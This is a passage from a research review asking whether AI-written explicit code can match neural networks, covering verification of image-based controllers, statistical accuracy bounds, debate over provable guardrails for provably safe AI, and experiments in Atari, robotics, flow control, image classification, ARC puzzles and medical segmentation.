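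One can try to prove the contract by modelling the camera as well. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system might meet in the real world. Researchers therefore train a generative network to produce the images that the camera would plausibly take from each position, connect it to the controller, and verify the two together. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) extended the approach to emergency braking in cars, with more modern types of network.

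The guarantee is only as strong as the generative network, as the 2021 paper acknowledges. That paper includes a measure of how well the network covers the plausible images, but covering more of them may make the proof harder. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), designers give generative networks extra random inputs to vary the images, whereas a verifier needs the set of possible images for each position to be small.

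Specifying the whole system can produce a useful theorem about its actions, even when nobody can specify the perception they depend on. But the theorem holds whether the vision system is code or a neural network, as long as that system meets its contract. This weakens the case for replacing the network at all, and favours systems that combine networks with verified parts.

### Accuracy on test data

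People who cannot define a dog can still label pictures of dogs and count a program's mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a limit on how misleading the count can be. If a program's true accuracy is *p*, and its measured accuracy on *n* independent cases is *p̂*, then

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 cases, that is 0.0136, so the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million cases.

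This calculation depends only on which answers the program got right, not on its length, its readability or any proofs about it. If a network and a piece of code both score 97% on the same 10,000 cases, the margin is the same for both.

There is one exception, though it matters little in practice. A related bound lets us judge a short program by the same examples we used to find it, because there are so few short programs that none is likely to fit a million examples by luck. With a million training examples, the true accuracy of a 1 KB program is within about 5 points of its training accuracy. For the 125 MB code of a compressed language model, the same formula gives a useless margin of more than 100 points. Setting aside a million cases as a test gives a margin of 0.14 points for either program.

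Hoeffding's bound holds only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the program will handle in use, and if nobody has used the test cases to choose the program. If an AI writes a thousand programs and keeps the one that scores best on the 10,000 cases, the margin has to be 2.3 points to cover all thousand. A new camera, an unusual winter or an opponent looking for weaknesses can make the cases in use so different from the test cases that the measured accuracy is irrelevant.

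A program that makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a program processing 30 camera pictures a second would make an error every two minutes or less on average, although errors tend to cluster in successive pictures.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* compares this with ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. On its reading, the standard requires engineers to take every failed test seriously, because they can remove any known error from ordinary software. Learned components, however, normally fail some tests. Readable code would make a particular failure easier to correct. But once programmers have used a case to fix the code, that case can no longer serve as an independent test, and in a task with many rare cases, each fix may help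 with very few others.

### Whether coarse constraints are enough

Omohundro thinks that coarse constraints, which don't require defining dogs, are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, although people will eventually want finer ones. He would put provable guardrails around technologies a hostile AI would need, including DNA synthesis machines, nuclear weapons and military drones. The first rules would mostly be existing human rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, put into a form that computers can check.

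In a critique, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not make that software fail, but no proof covered the descent through the atmosphere. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. He also argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

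Omohundro answered that known physics predicts everything in ordinary life to high accuracy, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight on an ideal spring obeys *m*x″ = −*k*x. Its energy, E = ½*m*x′² + ½*k*x², changes at the rate x′(*m*x″ + *k*x), which is zero, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/*k*) from its resting point. Another participant replied that such neat simplifications are very unlikely for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but maintained that people can still constrain them and prove that they stay within those constraints.

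Much of this disagreement arises because the two men have different specifications in mind. One could prove that a machine's software never produces a sequence on a given list of pathogens, because that requirement concerns only strings of letters. Dickson is surely right that nobody can prove the machine never produces anything harmful, since that is a claim about human bodies. A machine that meets the first requirement might still produce a new, unlisted pathogen. The same difficulty arises between computers. One critic asked how to specify that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

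Coarse constraints are therefore most convincing where the danger lies in access to something people can name, such as a machine, a password or a list. But they don't resolve the competitiveness objection, because a guardrail around a DNA synthesiser works the same way whether the request comes from verified code or a neural network. If guardrails like this are enough for safety, then safety doesn't require the strict version of the proposal, in which only verified code runs.

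### A theorem about accuracy and trust

A recent theorem appears to set a more fundamental limit on reliable AI. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

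The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. Take a system A that judges whether programs always finish, and write a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "G finishes", G goes into an endless loop. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. An accurate A cannot output "G finishes", because G would then loop forever. So G stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning. A has to abstain, since "G does not finish" would also be false. This version assumes that A always finishes and behaves the same way each time. The full proof drops both assumptions by having G check a written record of A's steps instead of running A.

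Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through graphs, and determining whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. The limit remains even if some error is allowed. Suppose A always finishes and any probability it gives must be within 0.25 of the truth. There is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which A must return no estimate.

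The theorem applies to any system that runs as a program, so it gives networks no advantage over verified code. Existing networks fall outside it only because they sometimes give wrong answers. Its hard cases also differ from ordinary work, because each one contains a call to the system that has to judge it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that such calls may become plausible as AI systems become more general. Developers could extend A to handle G, but the extended system would have its own hard case.

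Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the hardware would refuse some programs that are safe. Omohundro has answered the older version of this worry, based on Turing's result, by noting that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, since an AI can write its programs so that a proof exists. That seems a good answer to the theorem too, but it doesn't help with recognising a dog in a photograph. The theorem is about problems that a human can solve with a proof, and nobody who recognises a dog can prove that it is one.

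## Experiments in games and control: programs written by AI against trained networks

Video games and simulated robot and fluid tasks have a built-in score, so researchers can compare a program with a neural network without first having to define success, as they would for photographs of dogs. In 2025 and 2026, several groups had language models write code for such tasks and compared its performance with that of trained networks. The code is a programmatic policy, a human-readable program that takes the current state of the game or simulation and returns the next action. The networks learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights through trial and error to make rewarded actions more likely. Most of the comparisons use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a 2017 method that limits how much each adjustment can change the network's behaviour.

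### From 387 to 864 in Breakout

Weng (2026, *Learning Beyond Gradients*) wanted a way to test game software that used fewer resources than running a neural network on it. Weng gave the job to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the GPT-5.4 model. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs, tests and revises code in a loop. Simply asking for a strategy that solves Breakout gave mediocre results, so Weng asked the agent to maintain a whole experiment. It had to try out the controls, write code to locate the objects, write a policy, play full games, log the scores and look through replays for the cause of each failure. It then revised the policy, simplified the code and checked that the old scores still held.

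In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score, 864. The agent first found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen, then used their positions to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory stored them. From the ball's position (*x*, *y*) and velocity (*v*ₓ, *v*ᵧ), the policy predicted where the ball would come down:

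landing point = *x* + *v*ₓ · (*y*ₚ − *y*) / *v*ᵧ,

where *y*ₚ is the height of the paddle, and the path reflects off the side walls. The first version scored 99, and a later one 387. By then the policy returned the ball reliably but had stopped scoring, because the ball was repeating a path that hit no bricks. The agent saw this in the replay and added a rule for breaking the loop. After 1,024 steps without a point, the policy aims up to 12 pixels to one side of the landing point, then to the other. This raised the score to 507.

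The paddle next failed on fast, low balls because it aimed too far ahead of them. The agent reduced the lead from six steps to three for these balls, which raised the score to 839. Gaining the last 25 points took more trial and error, and many changes had no effect. Late in the game, the deliberate sideways aim pulled the paddle away from balls it needed to hit, so the agent gradually reduced this aim to zero over the ball's last eight steps. It also shifted the paddle's assumed position by two pixels to allow for the delay between a command and the movement. The final version scored 864 in all three games.

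The result is a compact algorithm, and a patient programmer could have written every rule in it. Weng argues that such rules used to fail because they took too much work to maintain, since a fix for one case would break another. Coding agents reduce that work, but the rules can still affect one another. Weng notes that an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other can be harder to maintain than 500 lines in separate parts.

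### Fifty-seven Atari games

Breakout might have been a lucky choice, so Weng ran the same procedure on a standard set of 57 Atari games, three times per game with the screen as input and three times with the console's memory, for 342 runs in total. The agents received no hints during the runs. Scores are relative to a human player's, and the summary figure is the median over the games.

The programs improved faster at first, but the networks later overtook them. After about a million steps of play, the median score was 0.32 for programs that used the screen and 0.26 for those that used memory, well above that of networks trained with PPO for as long. After 9.7 million steps, the programs reached 0.81 and 0.59, whereas two standard versions of PPO reached about 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. With the better type of input chosen for each game, the programs finished at 0.83, between the two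 versions of PPO at 0.80 and 0.98. Weng also reports 1.18 for the best single run of each game, but those runs were selected after their scores were known. Results also varied widely between games. The programs did relatively well at Tennis, Skiing and Bowling, while PPO did much better at Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

Counting steps of play favours the agent. PPO starts with random weights and learns only from play, whereas GPT-5.4 had already been trained on a vast amount of text, very probably including descriptions of these games. The comparison leaves out both that training and the computing the agent used to read logs and write code. This matters little for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which assumes that powerful networks make the discoveries. The more relevant test for their proposal is how well the finished program performs against the best network available, and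 PPO is a modest baseline. Later networks such as MuZero score many times higher than PPO on the median Atari game, though with far more training.

The usual approach failed on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to collect keys and avoid traps over a long route. In an earlier attempt, a search through the game's states brought the player closer to the first key but earned no points. One of the 342 runs reached 400 points by playing back a fixed sequence of 86 groups of actions, almost ignoring the screen. Such a recording works only if the game responds the same way every time, and Weng had switched off the random repetition of actions that some researchers use to prevent this. Weng doesn't consider the recording a general policy for the game, and thinks tasks like this need programs with search, long-term memory and ways to recover from mistakes.

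### Programs that start from a list of objects

Two other Atari studies use OCAtari, a tool that turns each image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, so the program does not have to find them itself. In the earlier study, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) also supplied outlines of the main functions, including one for Breakout that covered aiming at valuable bricks and opening a tunnel through the wall. A language model filled in and revised the code, with written hints that depended on the program's latest score. The table gives the scores and training times alongside those of PPO and DQN, an older method.

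| Game | AI-written program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,669 |

The time savings depend heavily on the setup. Kuang and colleagues mention that a highly optimised setup running 32 copies of the game at once can train a network to score about 450 at Breakout in 33 minutes. The human help also mattered, since the model's best Pong score was 7 instead of 21 when it received only the rewards from short stretches of play.

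*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the language model, which for the Atari games was the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The model receives a description of the object list, the available actions and some general advice, such as to act on where objects are going instead of where they are. It then writes a Python function that plays the game. After each game, the model receives the record and score and rewrites the function. After 20 games, the researchers keep the best version.

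In Pong, one early version of the program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, which is where the ball will be five steps later. It also made the paddle stop within 4 pixels of the target instead of 8. In the next game, the score rose from −8 to 18, out of a maximum of 21.

On all six games that Ahmed and colleagues tried, these programs beat a network trained with PPO for 100,000 steps. Against a network trained for 20 million steps, they won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby but lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. On most of the games, the program had used fewer than 60,000 steps. However, each score is the median over three runs of the best single game in each run, which rewards an erratic program for one good game. The runs were erratic, with 72% of the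 360 games scoring below their run's previous best.

Once written, a program took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, while the PPO network took 76.5. This gives some support to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that ordinary code need not be slower than a network. These times cover only choosing an action from a ready-made observation, not turning the screen into a list of objects. Either would be fast enough for a game that shows 60 images a second, which leaves over 16,000 microseconds for each decision.

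In Breakout, the programs in *Code to Control* and in the 2025 study scored below PPO, but Weng's program later reached the maximum score. A program that good therefore existed all along, and the other two searches missed it. A poor result from one agent is thus weak evidence that no good program exists, particularly when the agent runs on a small model with 20 attempts.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether a program still works when its environment changes. They wrote three controllers for the standard version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and then altered the game's physics in eight ways. All three unmodified controllers survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. Refitting the numbers in a failed controller's code sometimes fixed it, but upward gravity required different rules.

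### Walking robots

Researchers usually test robot control in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One of its standard tasks is Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints that has to move forward. Codex first wrote a program that swings the legs in a fixed rhythm, left and right in opposite phase, which scored an average of about 2,290. Steering corrections and a more elaborate rhythm raised this to 3,162. Codex then added planning. At every step, the program uses MuJoCo itself to simulate dozens of small variations on the gait a few steps ahead, then carries out the first move of the best one. After further tuning, the average was about 6,006 over five runs. A similar design for HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, averaged about 11,837. Weng puts both scores in the range of common results from reinforcement learning.

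These policies use a copy of the physics they will face, which no real robot has. Verifying such a policy would also require accounting for the simulator it runs. Ahmed and colleagues' controllers do not plan, and they scored 1,004 and 3,959 on the same two tasks. The two studies may have used different versions of the tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that planning accounts for much of Weng's result.

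The controllers in *Code to Control* are also less purely code than they sound. For the robots, the language model (here Claude Opus 4.8) writes only a list of 14 quantities to calculate from the robot's state *o* and the time *t*, such as its tilt, its forward speed and a sine wave to keep rhythm. A random search then finds the matrix *W* in

action = *W* · φ(*o*, *t*),

where φ is that list, rescaled, and a final step limits each action to the permitted range. HalfCheetah has six motors, so *W* contains 84 fitted numbers. This is a very small network with inputs that a person can name. It is far easier to analyse than a large network, but nobody chose the 84 numbers for a reason that one could write down.

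The robot experiments include no direct comparison with PPO. The strongest baseline, a planner with access to the true simulator, scored 893 on HalfCheetah, less than a tenth of what Weng's planning policy scored. On some tasks, the robot earns points for every step it stays upright, so a high score doesn't always mean it moved forward. The humanoid controller scored 473 but ended slightly behind where it started. The HalfCheetah controller gets no such points and covered about 213 metres in 1,000 steps.

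### A lander, a liquid film and a factory

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used GPT-4o to evolve programs for LunarLander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft. They kept a population of ten programs and had the model revise and combine the better ones over many generations. The best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three bands of altitude, each with its own thresholds for firing the engines. It succeeded in 70% of landings, against 60% for a network trained with PPO for a million steps, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214, because its failed landings went badly.

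This is weak evidence for either side. Guo and colleagues scored programs on ten landings each, and if the success rates come from samples of that size, the program and the network differ by a single landing. The PPO network used default settings, while the 59-line program came from an extended search. With the normal search budget, the same method succeeded only 40% of the time.

Fluid flow is a harder test and closer to engineering. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave coding agents 13 simulated problems, such as reducing drag in a turbulent channel. They allowed the agents the same amount of simulation as the neural networks trained for comparison. They banned the agents' code from using neural networks or copying the simulator to look ahead, which ruled out the kind of planning Weng's robots relied on. The programs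 beat the best of three reinforcement-learning methods on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. In one turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network.

One problem involves a thin film of liquid running down a surface, where small jets have to flatten the waves. For each jet, the program looks at a short stretch of the flow upstream and calculates

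σ = μ − 0.585*s* + 0.922κ − 0.228ℓ,

where μ is the average excess flow, *s* the slope, κ the curvature and ℓ the excess at the last point. The jet's action is roughly −0.348 times the value that σ had 11 steps earlier, with further adjustments for the jet's position and for smoothness. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensor to the jet. To move from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed a few numbers, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. An engineer can follow all of this, although the coefficients came from trial and error and describe no known law of fluids.

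Scores depended heavily on the coding agent. On seven of the problems, Garnier and colleagues report average normalized scores of 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Codex cost an average of $11.90 per problem and Claude $12.79, excluding the cost of training the models. Because models from roughly the same period differed this much, losses by one year's coding agents are a poor guide to how the next year's will perform.

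Factory scheduling involves no perception. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) use local search, rather than a language model, to find programs that decide which job a machine should take next. One of their programs takes a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. If the sum is positive, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If not, a second sum determines whether it picks the job with the fewest operations left or the one with the shortest next operation. Hu and colleagues report that their programs produce better schedules than trained networks do and, on large problems, come close to or beat a general-purpose solver given an hour to run.

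### Games nobody had published

Language models have probably read a lot about Breakout and Pong, so an agent that writes a strong policy may be recalling a known strategy. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) rules this out by using 20 unpublished families of puzzle games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The models could read each game's source code and had to produce a player for levels they had not seen, drawn in unfamiliar colours and styles. The test uses newer models than the other studies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Weng's experiments went no further than GPT-5.4. It does not replicate those experiments, because the games differ and the models had access to the source code.

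Each model wrote Python programs and also set all 57,289 weights of a fixed neural network by hand, without any training. After feedback on their attempts, the four strongest models' Python players solved 97 to 100% of the new levels, and their hand-written networks solved 33 to 56%. The gap grew as the games got harder. The networks fell to 27% on the hard games, while the programs stayed above 95% at every difficulty.

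When trained on the levels that the models had seen, the same network solved at most 11% of the new ones. Lehmann points out that this gap between code and trained networks mainly reflects their access to information. The models read the rules, whereas the trained networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game to learn from. The network was large enough for the task, since it solved 90% of the test levels when they were included in its training data.

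Another, simpler explanation for Python's advantage over hand-written weights is that a program can contain a copy of the game and search through future moves, which a fixed network cannot do. When Lehmann told the models not to simulate or search, their Python players solved only 40%. But programs still did well without unlimited search. In another trial, networks that the models designed themselves, which could include loops of fixed length, solved 79%, while Python programs under the same limits on loops and computation solved 91%.

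The networks that the models designed were effectively programs. In these networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two, set to perform logical steps such as AND and NOT. When GPT-6 Astra's designs were given fresh random weights and trained in the ordinary way, they solved about 1% of the new levels. The test therefore compares two ways of writing down known rules, and it doesn't show whether code can capture what a network learns from data when nobody knows the rules.

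### Seeing for oneself

Some of these programs did read the screen. Weng's agent first scored 864 by reading the console's memory, then replaced the memory reader with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by colour. The new version reached 864 in its seventh game, after 14,504 steps, though it reused the old version's strategy. In VizDoom, a first-person shooter, the agent wrote code that identifies enemies, supplies and doorways by colour and brightness. Over ten games in a battle level it averaged 557 points, and its lowest score was 440, but Weng gives no network's score for comparison.

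A simpler VizDoom level, in which the player has to pick up a medical kit at the right moment, shows roughly how much the program's score drops when it has to find objects in the image itself. A policy that received information about the objects scored about 1.01 over ten games. The one that worked from the image averaged 0.94, with one game as low as 0.29.

Old video games are an easy test of vision because they draw the same object in the same few colours every time. The puzzle games vary their colours and shapes, but Lehmann notes that their source code still specifies exactly how each object appears, and considers natural images the real test. Weng is otherwise enthusiastic but cannot imagine pure Python code solving ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

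One of the flow experiments also suggests that programs may have trouble with rich inputs. In a problem where jets reduce the drag on a cylinder, Garnier and colleagues gave the agent measurements derived from the whole simulated flow instead of a limited set of sensors. The best program scored −0.333, worse than the −0.124 of the program that used only the sensors, while the best network scored 0.0005 without the extra data. They suggest that more information may give the agent more to search through. This is a single problem, but a network trained on raw images has to process far more input than this.

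### Readable is not the same as verified

None of these studies reports a machine-checked proof about any of its programs. Weng's agent relies on replays and regression tests, and Lehmann states that the written players are not guaranteed to be correct. Kuang and colleagues list formal verifiability among the advantages of programmatic policies, and Guo and colleagues say people can formally verify theirs, but neither group reports doing so.

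The lander shows how much proving that code follows a rule differs from proving that it succeeds at its task. In the excerpt that Guo and colleagues print, the last phase begins with a rule that fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than 0.2 units. A proof checker could quickly confirm that the code does this. But the program fails 30% of the time, so nobody could prove that it always lands successfully.

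A stronger theorem might hold for the Breakout policy, namely that it clears both walls from every possible start. This is easy to specify because the game is itself a short program with exact rules. Three perfect games are far from proving it, though. A proof would have to follow the ball through thousands of steps and account for thresholds, such as 1,024 steps and 12 pixels, that the agent found by trial and error.

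## Experiments on images: how far explicit code gets without a network

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on hand-designed features. A feature is a function that turns an image, or part of one, into numbers that help to classify it. One widely used feature, SIFT, divides a small patch of the image into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. These 128 numbers change little when the object moves, turns or gets brighter. A simple classifier, fitted to labelled photographs, then combined the numbers from many patches to identify the object.

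The annual ImageNet contest tested how well programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none was right. The 2011 winner, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet, a deep neural network that learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that used hand-designed features. The winning network in 2017, the contest's last year, had an error rate of about 2.3%. Researchers now usually allow only one guess, and by that measure AlexNet was right about 60% of the time and the best networks now exceed 90%. Further progress is hard to measure because some of the test labels are wrong.

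No program without a network seems to have come close since, but the people who tried could not keep working on it for nearly as long as an AI could. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng, whose coding agent mastered Breakout, still names complex perception as a limit of code. His plan for robots uses small specialised networks for perception and code for rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes. This is his judgment rather than an experimental result, and several recent experiments have tested it, starting with very easy images.

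### Features written by a language model

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had language models, rather than people, write the features. In their method, LeaPR, each feature is a short Python function that takes an image, a chess position or a text and returns one number. A decision tree combines the features by comparing one of them with a threshold at each node and branching on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

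The more successful of the two procedures grows the tree and writes the features together. At each step, it finds the leaf responsible for the most errors and gives the language model the comparisons that lead there. For chess and text, it also gives the model some of the examples from that leaf. The model proposes new features, and the procedure splits the leaf using the feature and threshold that separate the examples best. For one leaf that contained mostly 8s and 5s, GPT-5 mini wrote a function that counts endpoints (ink pixels with only one ink neighbour), which a 5 has and an 8 does not. The other procedure requests features ten at a time and gives the model feedback on how useful the earlier ones were.

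Poesia and Sampaio collect up to 1,000 features, then fit a random forest of 500 trees. Each tree is grown on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. The most expensive runs cost $5 in model fees.

The easiest test was MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing. The table gives the share of images that each method labelled correctly.

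| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (network) | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-50 (network) | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| LeaPR, best of four versions | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| LeaPR, worst of four versions | 89.3% | 80.3% |

The best LeaPR version comes within about two points of the networks, though on MNIST it makes roughly two and a half times as many errors. A forest that used only the brightness of each pixel, with no AI-written code, beat three of the four LeaPR versions on both image sets and came within 0.2 points of the best one on the clothing set. Poesia and Sampaio caution that these sets serve mostly as "sanity checks" for vision models, partly because raw pixels do so well on them. LeaPR got its results without showing the language model any images. The model received only the names of the classes in each leaf, so its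 code relied on guesses about how a T-shirt, for example, would look in a small grey picture.

### The same method on chess and text

In chess, LeaPR had to estimate White's chance of winning, and Poesia and Sampaio compared its estimates with those of Stockfish, the strongest public chess program. A chess teacher would recognise many of LeaPR's features, such as the total value of each side's pieces or how close the pawns are to promotion. The version that was best at choosing moves learned from 200,000 positions. When it picked the move with the best predicted outcome, it matched Stockfish's move 33.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for random moves. A network with 270 million parameters, trained on 50 million positions, matched it 30.3% of the time.

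But other researchers had trained the same network on 500 million positions and reached 58.5%, while LeaPR gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000. Weng's Atari programs also started fast before the networks overtook them. One likely reason, according to Poesia and Sampaio, is that each LeaPR feature works directly on the input and cannot use another feature's result, whereas a deep network builds its features in layers. This is a limit of LeaPR rather than of code in general, since functions in ordinary programs can call one another.

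The text task was to distinguish human writing from that of AI chatbots. LeaPR scored 98.8 on F1, a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, against 99.0 for a specialised detector and 98.1 for a general language network. Two of LeaPR's three most influential features concern quotation marks, and one of these measures the share that are curly. People in this dataset used either curly or straight marks throughout a text, while the chatbots often mixed them. The third feature measures how much of the text is in brackets. A different word processor could change the two quotation-mark features without changing any of the words.

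A test on photographs of birds showed the same weakness. The task was to tell land birds from water birds, and some of the land birds had been pasted onto water backgrounds. LeaPR recognised all the land birds shown on land, but only 84% of those shown on water. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential features were functions described as detecting vegetation. The language model had also written features meant to describe the bird, but the forest did not use them. Anyone can find this fault by reading a few lines of code, which is an advantage over a network, but the program had still learned the same kind of shortcut that networks learn.

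### Writing a digit reader from memory

LeaPR fits its trees to thousands of labelled examples. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) tests what a much stronger model can do without labelled examples. The paper checks a report from MIT that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can write the weights of small neural networks directly. As in Lehmann's puzzle games, such a network is close to a program, because the model decides what each unit should detect.

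Astra was asked to write a network that recognises MNIST digits, giving all of its roughly 26,000 weights in a single reply, with no tools and no access to the images. In three attempts, its networks labelled 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images correctly, an average of 49.6%. A simpler method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, scored 82.0%. A network of the same shape reached 96.7% after ordinary training on 60,000 images.

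All three of Astra's networks had the same design. The first layer detected ink in certain regions, strokes and bars, and the insides of loops. The second compared these features with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks correctly identified 74 to 86% of 0s and 1s, but only 17 to 23% of 9s. The model was probably not recalling a network it had seen, because it did equally well when asked for one that reads digits turned on their side.

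Under the same conditions, Astra wrote networks that played a miniature Breakout well. Goworek and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a task has a program that can be translated into weights. They argue that a few rules are enough to play Breakout on a grid of zeros and ones, but that most tasks for which people train networks have no such program.

The digit test supports the narrower claim that an AI's general knowledge of what digits look like does not contain a good program for reading them. The average-image method that beat Astra is also a program, consisting of a table of 7,840 numbers and a few lines of code. A program that stores all 60,000 training images, about 47 MB, and copies the label of the closest one does better, scoring about 97%. A program can therefore match the small trained network on digits, but there may be no such program that anybody could write without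 looking at examples.

### Puzzles that do have a program

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by contrast, each puzzle is meant to follow a rule. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Somebody has written a program for each of the 400 training puzzles, so the difficulty is in finding the program.

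*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through short programs, while no entry based on deep learning exceeded 1%. All the leading entries searched for programs until 2024, when networks that continued training on each new puzzle reached 55.5%.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison of the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained two versions of one 8-billion-parameter language model on the same kinds of puzzles. One wrote Python programs, and the other wrote out the answer grid directly. The first had the advantage of being able to run each program on the example pairs and discard those that failed. About 9% of the programs that passed still gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

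On 400 evaluation puzzles, the program writer solved 38% with up to 20,000 attempts per puzzle, and the direct version solved 43% after extra training on each puzzle. They solved different puzzles, so using the direct answer only when no program fitted raised the score to 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. On another set of puzzles, sorted by concept, the programs did better at counting, and the direct version did better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal than vertical, or nearer the top or the bottom.

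Li and colleagues describe this as code handling exact computation and networks handling fuzzier perception, but the examples don't show that code can't handle perception. A program can tell whether a shape on a small grid is wider than it is tall by comparing two numbers. The program writer probably failed on such puzzles because it didn't find the right comparison, which a better search might find.

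General-purpose language models now solve nearly all puzzles of the original type. Networks have overtaken program search even on puzzles that short programs can solve, which suggests that the 2024 division of labour reflected the methods of the time. But a model that can solve such a puzzle can often also write out the rule, so this success doesn't count against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

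### Outlining organs and tumours

Segmenting medical images is closer to practical work. The program marks every pixel that belongs to, for example, a tumour. Researchers compare the marked area *A* with an expert's area *B* using the Dice coefficient, 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the areas do not overlap. Two 100-pixel areas that share 80 pixels score 0.8.

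In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents labelled images for 13 such tasks. In one condition, the agents had four hours and could use only classical methods, with no neural networks. In another, they had eight hours and could write and train networks from scratch, but only on an ordinary processor. The reference was nnU-Net, a specialised network that the researchers trained on a graphics processor for a median of 18.9 hours per task. The table gives the best agent's score for both conditions.

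| Task | Classical code | Agent-trained network | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries, X-ray (CARDIAG) | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| Artery segments, X-ray (CARDIAG) | 0.255 | 0.328 | 0.381 |
| Narrowed arteries, X-ray (CARDIAG) | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.090 |
| Artery segments, X-ray (ARCADE) | 0.190 | 0.354 | 0.356 |
| Narrowed arteries, X-ray (ARCADE) | 0.370 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Fetal heart, ultrasound | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.719 |
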